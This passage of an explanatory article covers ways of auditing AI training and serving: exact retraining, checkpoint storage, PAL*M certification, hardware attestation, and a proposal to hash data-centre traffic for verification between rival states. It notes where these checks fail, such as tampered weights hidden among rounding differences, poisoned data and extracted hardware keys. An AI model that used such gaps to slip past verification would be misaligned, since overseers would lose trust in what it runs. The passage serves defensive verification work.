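Repeating training exactly is also difficult. The rounding differences that complicate rechecking a model's answers build up in training, because each step starts from the result of the last. For an exact repeat, thousands of chips have to combine their results in a fixed order, even when one fails and the company replaces it. The auditor could accept small differences instead, but an intruder could hide a small edit among them. Checkpoints also need a lot of storage. Training commonly keeps about 16 bytes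 per weight, including the optimiser's running averages, so a full checkpoint for a model with 405 billion weights would take up about 6.5 terabytes, and 100 checkpoints about 650 terabytes.

PAL\*M is an alternative that certifies a training run as it happens, so nobody has to repeat it. In a test with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, reading the data from disk and certifying it added about 6% to the training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that many machines could each certify their share of the data and multiply the hashes together, but they leave dishonest machines and distributed training to future work. Neither approach detects poisoned data, because a poisoned dataset gives the same result on every run.

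### The dispute over readiness

People already use services with these checks. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service in which the customer's software checks the attestation of a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPU before it sends a prompt. If someone substitutes tampered code, the check fails and the software does not connect. Gloria Z cites designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, and argues that companies have a commercial reason to fix the remaining problems because customers will pay for privacy.

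These services are good evidence that attestation works, but most of them exist to protect prompts. Cohere's list of threats includes substituted code but not substituted weights. Cohere also lists timing leaks, deep physical access and closed-source firmware among the risks customers still have to accept.

The blog Unmitigated Risk writes that the infrastructure for attestation "does not work at scale", and cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their top challenge. The blog attributes this to the industry using hardware for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Intel built SGX to protect films and similar content from the owner of a desktop computer. In the cloud, strangers' programs share the processor's caches, and researchers have published more than 50 attacks on protected environments since 2017. In March 2026, Mark Ermolov extracted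 a root key from a low-power consumer Intel chip, and no update can replace the key because it is fixed in the hardware.

The same blog praises Apple's system and says the technology reduces risk for most deployments, so the disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it sound. The IDC figure measures how hard organisations find attestation, and most organisations have mixed hardware and no control over the software at the other end. An AI company that buys identical servers, writes its own serving code and runs its own routers avoids much of that difficulty.

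The critics have the stronger case where the two sides don't trust the same chip makers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's MIRI working paper on agreements between rival states, does not rely on any single chain of hardware trust. It proposes attaching simple recording devices to the data centre's network cables. These would commit to hashes of the traffic, and inspectors would later rerun random samples on separate, isolated machines. The method could check that a data centre runs only approved models, and it would work with existing GPUs.

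It is still only a design, and it requires computations to repeat exactly, the same requirement that makes training hard to audit. Cankaya also points out that a hash mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, so any company enforcing a hash check will have to determine whether each mismatch came from an attack, a software bug or a cosmic ray.
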